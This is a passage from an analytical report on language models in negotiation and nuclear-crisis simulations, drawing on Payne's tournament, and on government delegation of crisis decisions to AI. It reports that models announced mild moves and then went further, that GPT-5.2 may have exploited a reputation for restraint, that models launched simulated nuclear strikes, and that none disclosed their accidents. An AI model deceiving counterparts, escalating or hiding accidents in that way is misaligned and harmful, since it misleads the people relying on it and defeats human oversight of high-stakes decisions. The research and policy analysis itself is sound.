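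A language model has no such rule unless someone provides one, and its timing varies widely. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares models with people in a sale where both sides could accept any price between $225,000 and $235,000. When only numerical offers were allowed, people conceded in bursts, usually settled near $230,000, and scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a measure of rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 and tended to concede too soon, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller, slightly more rigid than people.

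Models can also put off a useful move without being stubborn. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has them bargain over supply contracts when the seller doesn't know what type of buyer it faces. In theory, a seller who moves first should open with terms that lead different types of buyer to choose differently. The models understood the problem in outline, but they often opened with the same quantity for every type and tried to tell the buyers apart only in later rounds.

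Language model agents can concede, even though none of Payne's models did in a nuclear crisis. In these negotiations, a concession can bring an agreement that benefits both sides, which Payne's rules didn't allow. Most models settle in time when the deadline is set in turns, though some give away more than they need to. When it is set in seconds, many let an acceptable offer lapse.

We can't yet draw a full concession curve for the timed talks, which would plot the value of each offer to the agent receiving it against the seconds left. If the offers improved steadily and the other agent kept refusing them, the problem would be the refusals. If the offers stayed the same until time ran out, the agents would also be conceding too late. The total values that Sehgal and colleagues report would look the same in both cases.

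## Misreading an opponent's resolve

The easiest way to forecast an opponent's next move is to assume it will carry on as before. This assumption is least reliable near a deadline, because an opponent that held back when it could benefit from waiting may have no reason to hold back on the last turn.

### How much quiet turns should count

Until the last turn, an opponent that will strike at the end can look almost the same as one that never will. Suppose a game lasts 12 turns, and a player starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the opponent will strike at the end. An opponent of this kind shows restraint on 95% of earlier turns, while a truly restrained one always does. The chance that a late striker stays quiet for 11 turns is 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance of a strike:

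(0.3 × 0.57) / (0.3 × 0.57 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.20

After 11 turns without a strike, the chance that the opponent will strike falls only from 30% to about 20%. But a forecaster who assumes the opponent's behaviour won't change would put it near zero.

The answer depends on how well a late striker can hide.

| How often a late striker shows restraint before the end | Chance of a strike after 11 quiet turns |
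|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 60% | 0.2% |

An opponent's quiet turns are reassuring only if a dangerous opponent would have found it hard to stay quiet. A deadline makes staying quiet easy, because even a dangerous opponent loses little by waiting.

The right decision can change depending on whether the chance that the other driver will hold is 20% or zero. In the driving example, holding is better than swerving only if that chance is below 10%. At 20%, holding loses 12 on average and swerving loses 2. With 95% restraint, it would take 27 quiet turns to bring the chance below 10%, but the longest deadline in Payne's tournament was 20 turns.

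A better forecast has to start from the opponent's situation. In Payne's deadline games, a forecaster who had seen no aggression could still have worked out that a losing side had little reason to hold back at the end.

### How well the models forecast each other

Payne used scores on the escalation ladder to compare the models' forecasts of the opponent's next action with what the opponent did. A positive bias in the table means that the model underestimated the opponent's aggression.

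| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

At the bottom of the ladder, an error of 85 points covers the whole distance from a diplomatic protest to a full-scale assault, but near the top it is less than one rung.

Claude also made some large errors, despite its bias of nearly zero. When it guessed too low, it was off by 172 points on average, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2 and 179 for Gemini. Severe underestimates were rare on any one turn but more likely over a whole game. If they were equally likely on every turn, Claude would have about a 49% chance of making at least one in an 11-turn game, compared with 60% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5.2.

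The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because they played different mixes of deadline and open-ended games. Ten of Gemini's 14 appearances were in deadline games, compared with six of Claude's. Payne writes that the models were generally accurate in open-ended games but could be catastrophically wrong under a deadline. The table of errors combines both kinds of game, however, so the evidence for this difference comes from individual turns.

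### Four forecasts that failed

GPT-5.2 surprised its opponents on these four turns. The last column gives the level it chose, before any accident.

| Game | Turn | Forecaster | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff | 11 of 12 | Claude | 250, a nuclear test | 850, a threat against cities |
| Resources | 15 of 15 | Claude | 80, a conventional assault | 450, a tactical nuclear strike |
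| Regime survival | 19 of 20 | Gemini | 100, all-out conventional war | 725, several tactical strikes |
| First strike | 5 of 15 | Gemini | 350, a nuclear threat | 950, a final nuclear warning |

In the standoff, Claude was close to winning. GPT-5.2 had recently failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that this "suggests their resolve may be cracking". Claude also noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint. In the resource game, Claude relied on GPT-5.2's "100% reliability over 5 turns" and saw no reason for a change of tactics, although the game was about to end with GPT-5.2 behind.

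Gemini made a similar mistake in the regime survival game. It noted that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and predicted that fear of Gemini's larger arsenal would keep GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. In the first-strike game, Gemini described the danger almost exactly, writing that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" behaviour "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still forecast only a threat.

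An empty threat may come from a player that will never use nuclear weapons or from one that is seriously considering them, but Claude and Gemini both treated it mainly as a sign of weakness.

A model could reasonably forecast restraint even if its opponent then struck. The models had to name one action and rate their confidence as high, medium or low, so a forecaster who correctly saw a 20% chance of a strike would still have named something milder as the most likely move. The mistake would be to ignore that 20% when acting, and detecting it would require a probability for each possible action. Payne also chose these turns because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often forecasts near a deadline were right.

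### Signals and reputations

Payne counts a model's signal and its action as matching if they are within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible, open-ended games | 46% | 43% | 31% |
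| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible, deadline games | 47% | 67% | 23% |

Claude's overall rate averages over large differences between low-scoring and high-scoring actions. When its action scored below 200, it matched the signal 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time when its action scored between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

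Some of this pattern may come from how Payne counted. Announcing sanctions and then exchanging artillery fire counts as a match, because the two are only 40 points apart. Announcing a nuclear test and then making a nuclear threat counts as a mismatch, even though it is a move of only one rung. Payne also seems to group turns by what Claude did, so turns on which it went much further than it had announced end up in the higher groups. An opponent needs to know how often a given announcement leads to something worse, and Payne doesn't report that.

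Accidents may also inflate the count of deceptions. The models exceeded their signals by at least 50 points roughly 105 times, and the tournament had 46 accidents. Payne lists GPT-5.2's action on turn 19 of the regime survival game as 1000, its level after the accident. If the counts also use levels after accidents, as many as two in five of these apparent deceptions could have been accidental. Accidents could explain some of the severe underestimates too.

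Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 67% of the time in deadline games, more often than any other model's, which complicates the idea that they had learned to dismiss it. Payne suggests that opponents changed their view once GPT-5.2 began carrying out its threats. But the ratings are averages over whole games, so they don't show what opponents thought just before its first nuclear move. A high rating can also mean that a player reliably does what it says, including holding back.

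### Responses to threats and nuclear moves

Payne found 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27%) of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, so the overall rate mostly reflects GPT-5.2's threats. The rate for Claude's threats was about the same, at 29%, although Payne argues that Claude backed its threats more consistently. Opponents may have judged the two models' credibility differently but still responded in similar ways.

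These percentages don't show whether threats worked, because opponents sometimes used less force for other reasons, and Payne doesn't report how often they did so after turns without a threat. Threats may have helped if that rate was 15%, but they may have backfired if it was 40%.

Payne gives several figures for how often opponents de-escalated after a nuclear move:

| Figure | Moves counted | Number of moves |
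|---|---|---|
| 25% | All nuclear-level actions, apparently including warnings and threats | 268 |
| 18% | Actions scored 450 or higher | Not given |
| 14% | Actions scored 450 or higher, with a following turn | 28 |

The 25% and 14% figures can both be right because they cover different moves. The 18% and 14% figures are for the same level of escalation, and Payne doesn't explain the difference. A single turn could account for it, since 4 of 28 is 14% and 5 of 28 is 18%. In *Shall we play a game?*, however, Payne gives 25% as the figure for tactical nuclear use, which conflicts with both of the paper's figures for that level.

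The smallest count also leaves out the nuclear moves that worked best, because Payne could measure a response only if the game continued, and many nuclear moves won the game at once. Opponents who had another turn rarely backed down, but the 14% figure doesn't measure how often nuclear moves succeeded overall.

### Whether GPT-5.2 planned the surprise

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint in the regime survival game, but leaves open whether this was intentional. In reputational bargaining theory, a player gains by pretending to be stubborn. If it was intentional, GPT-5.2 did the opposite, pretending to be mild until its opponent stopped preparing for a strike.

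A change in incentives explains the same moves more simply than a trap does. GPT-5.2 had reasons to hold back while it could still recover, and lost them when time ran out. Its explanation on turn 19 fits this account, since it covers the score and the approaching end of the game but doesn't mention a trap. In the first-strike game, GPT-5.2 chose 950 by turn 5, which left little time to build a reputation.

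GPT-5.2 could also build only a limited reputation. Opponents saw a full list of its signals and actions for only the last five turns, and Payne describes no memory that carried over between games. Its passivity in the open-ended games therefore couldn't have misled Gemini in a later one. On turn 18 of the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat and then fought conventionally. A player trying to look harmless would be unlikely to make such a threat, although one planning ahead might bluff so that its next threat looked empty.

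Reading the model's reasoning could help settle the question. *Poker Arena* (2026) takes this approach to bluffing, because a deliberate bluff and a reckless bet can look the same in the betting record. It combines that record with another model's judgment of whether the player's written reasoning shows an intention to bluff. Researchers could similarly search GPT-5.2's private reasoning from turns 1 to 18 for plans to exploit its restraint. Finding such plans would be strong evidence of intent, while finding none would be weaker evidence against it, since the written reasoning may be incomplete.

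In a further experiment, researchers could tell GPT-5.2 that its opponent can't see its past moves, which would remove any reason to build a reputation. If it still held back early and struck late, incentives alone would be enough to explain the pattern. Researchers could also reveal the deadline only two turns before the end, when it would be too late to prepare a deception.

A player's response to an accident is another clue to its intentions. But *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-5.2's two all-out wars ended their games immediately. GPT-5.2 therefore had no later turn to back down or exploit the result.

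### How well models infer what an opponent is like

Newer experiments let researchers check a model's beliefs about its opponent against the truth. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The opponent is a program that predicts the player's next move, so the researchers know its exact prediction. They asked GPT-5.4 to estimate that prediction from records of earlier rounds. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while a constant answer of 50% would have been off by about 11.

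GPT-5.4 was much better at using the program's true expectation than at inferring it. It chose the better move in 52 of 54 decisions when the researchers told it the expectation, up from 36 when they did not.

Correct beliefs helped much less in the price negotiations that Zhang and colleagues ran. Some models received the exact probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to the other side's price limit, urgency and attitude. These probabilities closed only 1% of the performance gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal program, and 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20. When the models were told the true values instead, both closed the whole gap.

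The games may explain why the two results differ. In hide-and-seek, a player only needs to know which hiding place is more likely, so an estimate of 55% leads to the same move as 95%. In bargaining and chicken, the size of the probability matters. A model told of a 20% chance of a strike might still plan for the more likely outcome and hold.

Models may also react too little to new evidence late in a game. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to extract three open-weight models' beliefs about an opponent from their internal activity. In repeated two-choice games, these beliefs at first changed in line with Bayes' rule, but by round 10 their agreement with it had fallen to less than half its initial level. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and most recent moves were easier to recover from this activity than those in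 the middle. A model could therefore keep its early impression of an opponent despite later evidence against it.

The opponents in those repeated games never changed their strategy, so it was correct to assume that they wouldn't. None of these three studies includes an opponent that turns aggressive at a deadline, so a model could score well on all of them and still fail to predict how GPT-5.2 behaves near one.

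*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tests models on a chess variant in which a hidden fact can change during play. Each side can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it thought were more likely than not to be royal, but only one was. Players usually protect their royal piece, so the pieces they leave open to capture are unlikely to be royal, and the model seems to have ignored this. The result may overstate the problem for other models, because this one had the worst-calibrated confidence of all those tested in a benchmark Joshi cites. Four other configurations showed the same pattern more weakly.

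There is less evidence on bluffing. Joshi also cites a study of Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role. Models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and the other players judged statements correctly only about 52% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that a trained program won 55% of 1,000 hands of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, against OpenAI's o3. The researchers read o3's reasoning and found that it wasn't adapting to the other players.

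### Comparison with human misperception

Payne compares the models' errors with those that the political scientist Robert Jervis studied in human leaders. Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, examined how biases distort leaders' views of an adversary's intentions. According to Payne, Jervis showed that such errors can produce a spiral of hostility from harmless beginnings. Before the First World War, for example, leaders underestimated their opponents' resolve and overestimated their own powers of persuasion.

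GPT-5.2's forecasts resemble that example, since they underestimated aggression on average. GPT-5.2 also tended to attribute its own caution to others. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 blamed "poor self-calibration" without considering that this might be deliberate. Gemini expected too much aggression, which can contribute to escalation by making an attack look like self-defence. The models therefore don't share a single human-like bias.

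None of the three models told their opponents about their accidents, although the prompt invited them to consider doing so. The opponents tended to interpret the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents had little information without an explanation, so its absence may have contributed as much to the misreading as bias did.

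The models could also identify an escalatory spiral and still escalate. In a first-strike game against Gemini, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. But in a game against itself, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched several tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show rivals that pressure worked.

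## Handing crisis decisions to language models

A language model can affect a crisis even without the authority to act, because a leader may rely on its assessment of the other side. The harm a bad forecast or a missed deadline can do depends on how much of the decision a government hands over to the model.

### Four degrees of delegation

| Degree | What the model does | What people still do | How a deadline could cause trouble |
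|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condenses intelligence reports and messages | Work out the options and choose | Nobody has time to check what the summary leaves out |
| Proposing | Lists or ranks possible actions | Choose an action | Leaders may not look beyond the list |
| Negotiating | Makes and accepts offers within limits | Set the limits in advance | The model may run out of time or concede too much |
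| Acting | Makes moves without approval | Intervene if they can | The model may escalate before anyone can stop it |

Payne's models acted without approval, and Sehgal and colleagues' agents negotiated freely, so those results apply most directly to the last two degrees. In the single-decision studies, the model gave advice, but no person then decided whether to follow it.

### What governments use now

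The clearest public evidence comes from the United States and concerns the first two degrees. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the Pentagon's plan for joint command and control, which has three parts called "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is mainly for the second part, organizing and analysing incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The Pentagon also wants to integrate nuclear command and communications into the plan. Contractors have built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps leading to a strike. The paper is about AI in general, so it doesn't show that a language model has a role in nuclear command.

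Jensen and colleagues cite more direct evidence on language models, including a Pentagon press release from December 2025 about a platform called GenAI.mil, the State Department's AI strategy from September 2025, and a Washington Post article from March 2026 whose headline calls Anthropic's Claude "central to U.S. campaign in Iran". The headline doesn't establish how much was delegated to Claude, since "central" could mean anything from summarizing reports to proposing targets.

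The models in use may change quickly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary on US defence law, that the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over contract terms in February 2026. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to review their purchasing so that they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

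Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems, but gives no details about China or Russia. There is much less public evidence of foreign ministries letting a model negotiate for them. Some autonomous weapons can attack targets without a person approving each one, but that is a far narrower power than deciding whether to escalate a crisis.

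### Promises of human control

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, that have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Statement | Does it mention informing a decision? |
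|---|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France | Will keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed similar wording at a 2024 summit | Yes |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | No |
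| China | Affirmed with the United States the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |

All of these promises are hard to reconcile with letting a model launch nuclear weapons on its own authority, but they restrict advice far less. Even a promise to keep a human in the loop when informing a decision allows a language model to write the president's briefing, as long as a person is also involved.

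States haven't agreed on what human control means. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" if they must select and authorize a weapon's targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve anything. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that national positions on these terms remain unclear. Russia has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law.

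### American law

In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, the US Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This covers only how a decision is carried out, so a model could still help to shape the decision itself.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A model that only briefs a commander probably falls outside the directive. Officials can also seek a waiver from its review process if there is an "urgent military need", which a crisis deadline would create. Under the act for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, by which time the crisis could be over.

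The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 people in the department use the system each year. A model that serves a small crisis team could therefore go unassessed, although its advice might matter more than that of any widely used system.

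These deadlines also contrast with the Pentagon's priorities. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Congress may go further in the act for 2027. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require that operators of autonomous and AI systems be able to intervene and take manual control, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. It doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill would.

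The ban was still a proposal in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while a Senate committee had approved the Senate's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI.

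### International agreements

The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI is the closest thing to an agreed international text on nuclear weapons and AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed it. It calls for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but it is not a treaty. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

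In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

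The new channel resembles one proposed in Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), which recommended that the two countries plan how to communicate in an emergency caused by AI. If officials used the channel fast enough, it could stop the other side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, as the models in Payne's tournament tended to do. But Xinhua's list includes no limit on AI in nuclear command, although Kimball had urged the two presidents to discuss one.

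### Speed, consistency and breadth

Supporters of delegation argue that a model can work faster than people, give steadier advice and think of more options.

New weapons leave less time to respond to an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, that some strategists have even proposed an automated American system for nuclear retaliation. A more modest hope is that AI will detect attacks earlier and more accurately, giving leaders longer to think.

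But a model isn't always fast, as the timed job negotiations showed, although newer models manage time better when they can check a clock.

Faster analysis also doesn't guarantee more time for thought. Suppose leaders have 20 minutes to decide and their staff need 12 to prepare a briefing, which leaves 8 for thought. If a model prepares the briefing in 2 minutes, the leaders have 18. But if the other side also speeds up and the leaders have only 10 minutes to decide, they are back to 8, with a briefing that nobody has had time to check. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. Unlike the destruction of a city in a nuclear strike, those losses were reversible.

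Models often answer the same escalation prompt differently from one run to the next. In Jensen and colleagues' study, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in at least one other run.

This variation lets officials rerun a model until it gives the advice they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, an official who asks three times has a 49% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and one who asks ten times has an 89% chance. Showing officials the results of many runs at once would make this harder and reveal how divided the answers are.

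A model can be consistent without being safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. We also don't know whether people would be more consistent, because Jensen and colleagues had no human participants, and they note that experts can disagree sharply too.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether their fixed options were too narrow by letting the models answer "none of the above" and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers in other areas. On arms control, they rejected both cooperation and non-cooperation in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions instead.

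Most of the 40 alternatives combined existing options or attached conditions to them. These are useful, since crises often end with a conditional offer, but they are modest evidence for breadth. They also show how a menu can keep a model from suggesting a compromise. Kimball worries about the reverse, that leaders will consider only the options on a machine's menu.

The case for delegation is strongest where people can catch mistakes before they cause harm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, sees opportunities to use AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but wants people to keep making the critical decisions. An engineer can check a maintenance forecast the next day, but a leader may have to act on a crisis forecast within minutes.

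### Throwing out the steering wheel

A government might also delegate in order to make a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could commit a government the way throwing out the steering wheel commits a driver in chicken, because a computer doesn't factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless someone programs it to.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would give launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

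The payoffs from the driving example show both the attraction and the danger. Without commitment, each driver in the mixed equilibrium loses 1 on average. If A hands the wheel to a machine that always holds, and B knows this, B swerves and A gains 10. But suppose the machine causes a crash by mistake with probability f, even though B was willing to yield. A can then expect:

10(1 − f) − 100f = 10 − 110f

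Delegating is better than the ordinary game only if f is below 10%. If the loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 1%, and if the loss is 100,000, it falls to 0.01%. So the worse the crash, the more reliable the machine has to be. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they are certain to crash, just as Schelling's bargainers are both committed when their letters cross in the post.

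A language model's behavior is also harder to announce and predict than a simple rule, such as launching when a sensor detects an attack, because the model's answers vary. Opponents may misjudge what it will do near a deadline, as they did with GPT-5.2. A government that delegates to such a model could give up its own chance to swerve without convincing the other side that it has done so.

Uncertainty could also help the government. An opponent that doesn't know what the model will do might yield to avoid the risk, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". But the government would face the same unknown risk, and it might not be able to stop the process if the opponent refused to yield.

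An opponent can also target an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which experienced officials and officers could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective by surveying members of the British public and Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All respondents first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries.

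In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public each read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
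|---|---|---|---|
| Is nuclear use more likely if NATO crosses the line? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Are people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Is accidental nuclear use more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The 2023 version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this statement out of the later surveys because a real system might have an override. The weaker result in the 2024 public survey could mean that people take an automated threat less seriously if someone might still stop it, but the surveys didn't test this directly.

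Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. On average, they put the chance at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39% after the automated one. Yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat than the one under Putin's control.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can reason or bargain with. They may also have expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. The first explanation would fit the idea that uncertainty can itself put pressure on an opponent.

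These experiments give governments some reason to consider automation, but the evidence is mixed. Survey respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis that would be hard to prove, and an opponent who doubted it might cross the line. The survey also involved no deadline, and its AI followed a fixed trigger, so the results don't show how people would respond to a language model with discretion.

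Threats also had drawbacks. In the first survey, both explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for defence spending. A government that wins one standoff by making threats might face a better-armed opponent in the next.

### Advice under time pressure

Leaving the final decision to a person may add little protection if that person usually accepts what the machine recommends. Automation bias is excessive trust in a computer's output. Kimball argues that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, especially because AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong.

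Two incidents from 1983 show how much an adviser can matter. In September, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. The same year, the Soviet Union placed nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Schwartz and Horowitz write that VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, contributed to the scare. Soviet officials had fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears.

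Summarising is the lowest degree of delegation, but it isn't automatically the safest. Petrov doubted a specific alarm, whereas a summary is harder to doubt because a reader can't see what it has left out. An official who reads only a model's summary may have no independent reason to question it.

Relying on a model's advice can be riskier when officials have less time to check it. Suppose the advice is dangerously wrong in 10% of cases. If officials have plenty of time and catch 80% of these errors, they act on bad advice in 2% of cases. If they are rushed and catch only 30%, they act on bad advice in 7% of cases, even though the model's error rate is the same.

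Neither Kimball nor Schwartz and Horowitz measure how much time pressure strengthens automation bias. Negotiators under time pressure rely more on mental shortcuts, and accepting a recommendation is an obvious shortcut. But some people may distrust a machine more when the stakes are high, so we can't assume that leaders in a crisis would react the same way as these negotiators.

An experiment could give officials the same scenarios with either 5 or 30 minutes to decide. Some would get language model advice that is good in half of the cases and bad in the rest, and a comparison group would get none. The most important measure would be how often officials followed the bad advice, because counting every time they followed advice would treat sensibly accepting a good recommendation as a failure.

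### What to require before a crisis

A government that wants to use a language model in a crisis should first test the same model with several different amounts of time left before a deadline. Chupilkin's experiment gives good evidence that telling agents when a game will end can change how they play, although the game was a prisoner's dilemma, not chicken. The evidence from nuclear simulations is weaker, because Payne changed the scenario along with the deadline. Testing is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

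The test has to set up the system as officials will use it, with the same instructions and documents, since Jensen and colleagues warn that these can change a model's behaviour. Officials would need to repeat the test whenever they switched models. They would also need many runs to check for rare failures. If a model never recommends a nuclear launch in 300 independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence at each of three distances from the deadline would take 900 runs.

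The system should also **show the model how much time is left**. The best experimental support for this comes from negotiation, where a countdown helped several models reach more deals. But in Chupilkin's games, knowing when the game would end led to more attacks. A countdown could therefore prevent missed deals but also encourage late attacks, so the tests should include the same clock as the real system.

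Officials also need to decide what happens if the model doesn't answer in time. If the model has authority to act, a missed deadline should normally leave things as they are. This recommendation is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, but models are known to answer late, and a launch can't be undone.

The model's options must also include concessions and extra time. Jensen and colleagues' test suggests that a narrow set of options can hide conditional offers. Listing concessions isn't enough, however, since Payne's models never chose the ones on their list. The other side must be able to accept an offer and give something in return, and officials should check whether the model ever makes an offer when doing so would clearly benefit it.

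There is less evidence for offering extra time. Payne's players couldn't change the turn limit, and Sehgal and colleagues' agents couldn't stop the clock. Researchers could let a model ask for an extension in half of the runs and see whether it escalates less in those runs. They should also check whether it uses the extra time to reach a deal or only to delay losing.

Finally, governments should leave the power to extend a deadline with people. A model could suggest an extension, but granting one means judging whether the other side is negotiating or preparing to attack, and models have made serious errors in such forecasts. People make such errors too, as Cold War crises show, but leaders can call each other and make private promises, as Kennedy's and Khrushchev's governments did. No experiment has compared people with models on this decision, so the case for leaving it to people is mainly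 about accountability and the chance to correct a mistake.

This power is useful only if the deadline can move. A government can extend its own ultimatum, and two governments can agree to prolong talks, but they can't slow an incoming missile. Moving away from plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation, as Kimball recommends, would give leaders more time to respond.

If both sides expect an extension, they have less reason to concede before the original deadline. An ultimatum is also a weaker commitment if a leader can postpone it. A government that wants others to believe its threats may therefore resist this requirement most strongly in the crises where a way to stop is most valuable.
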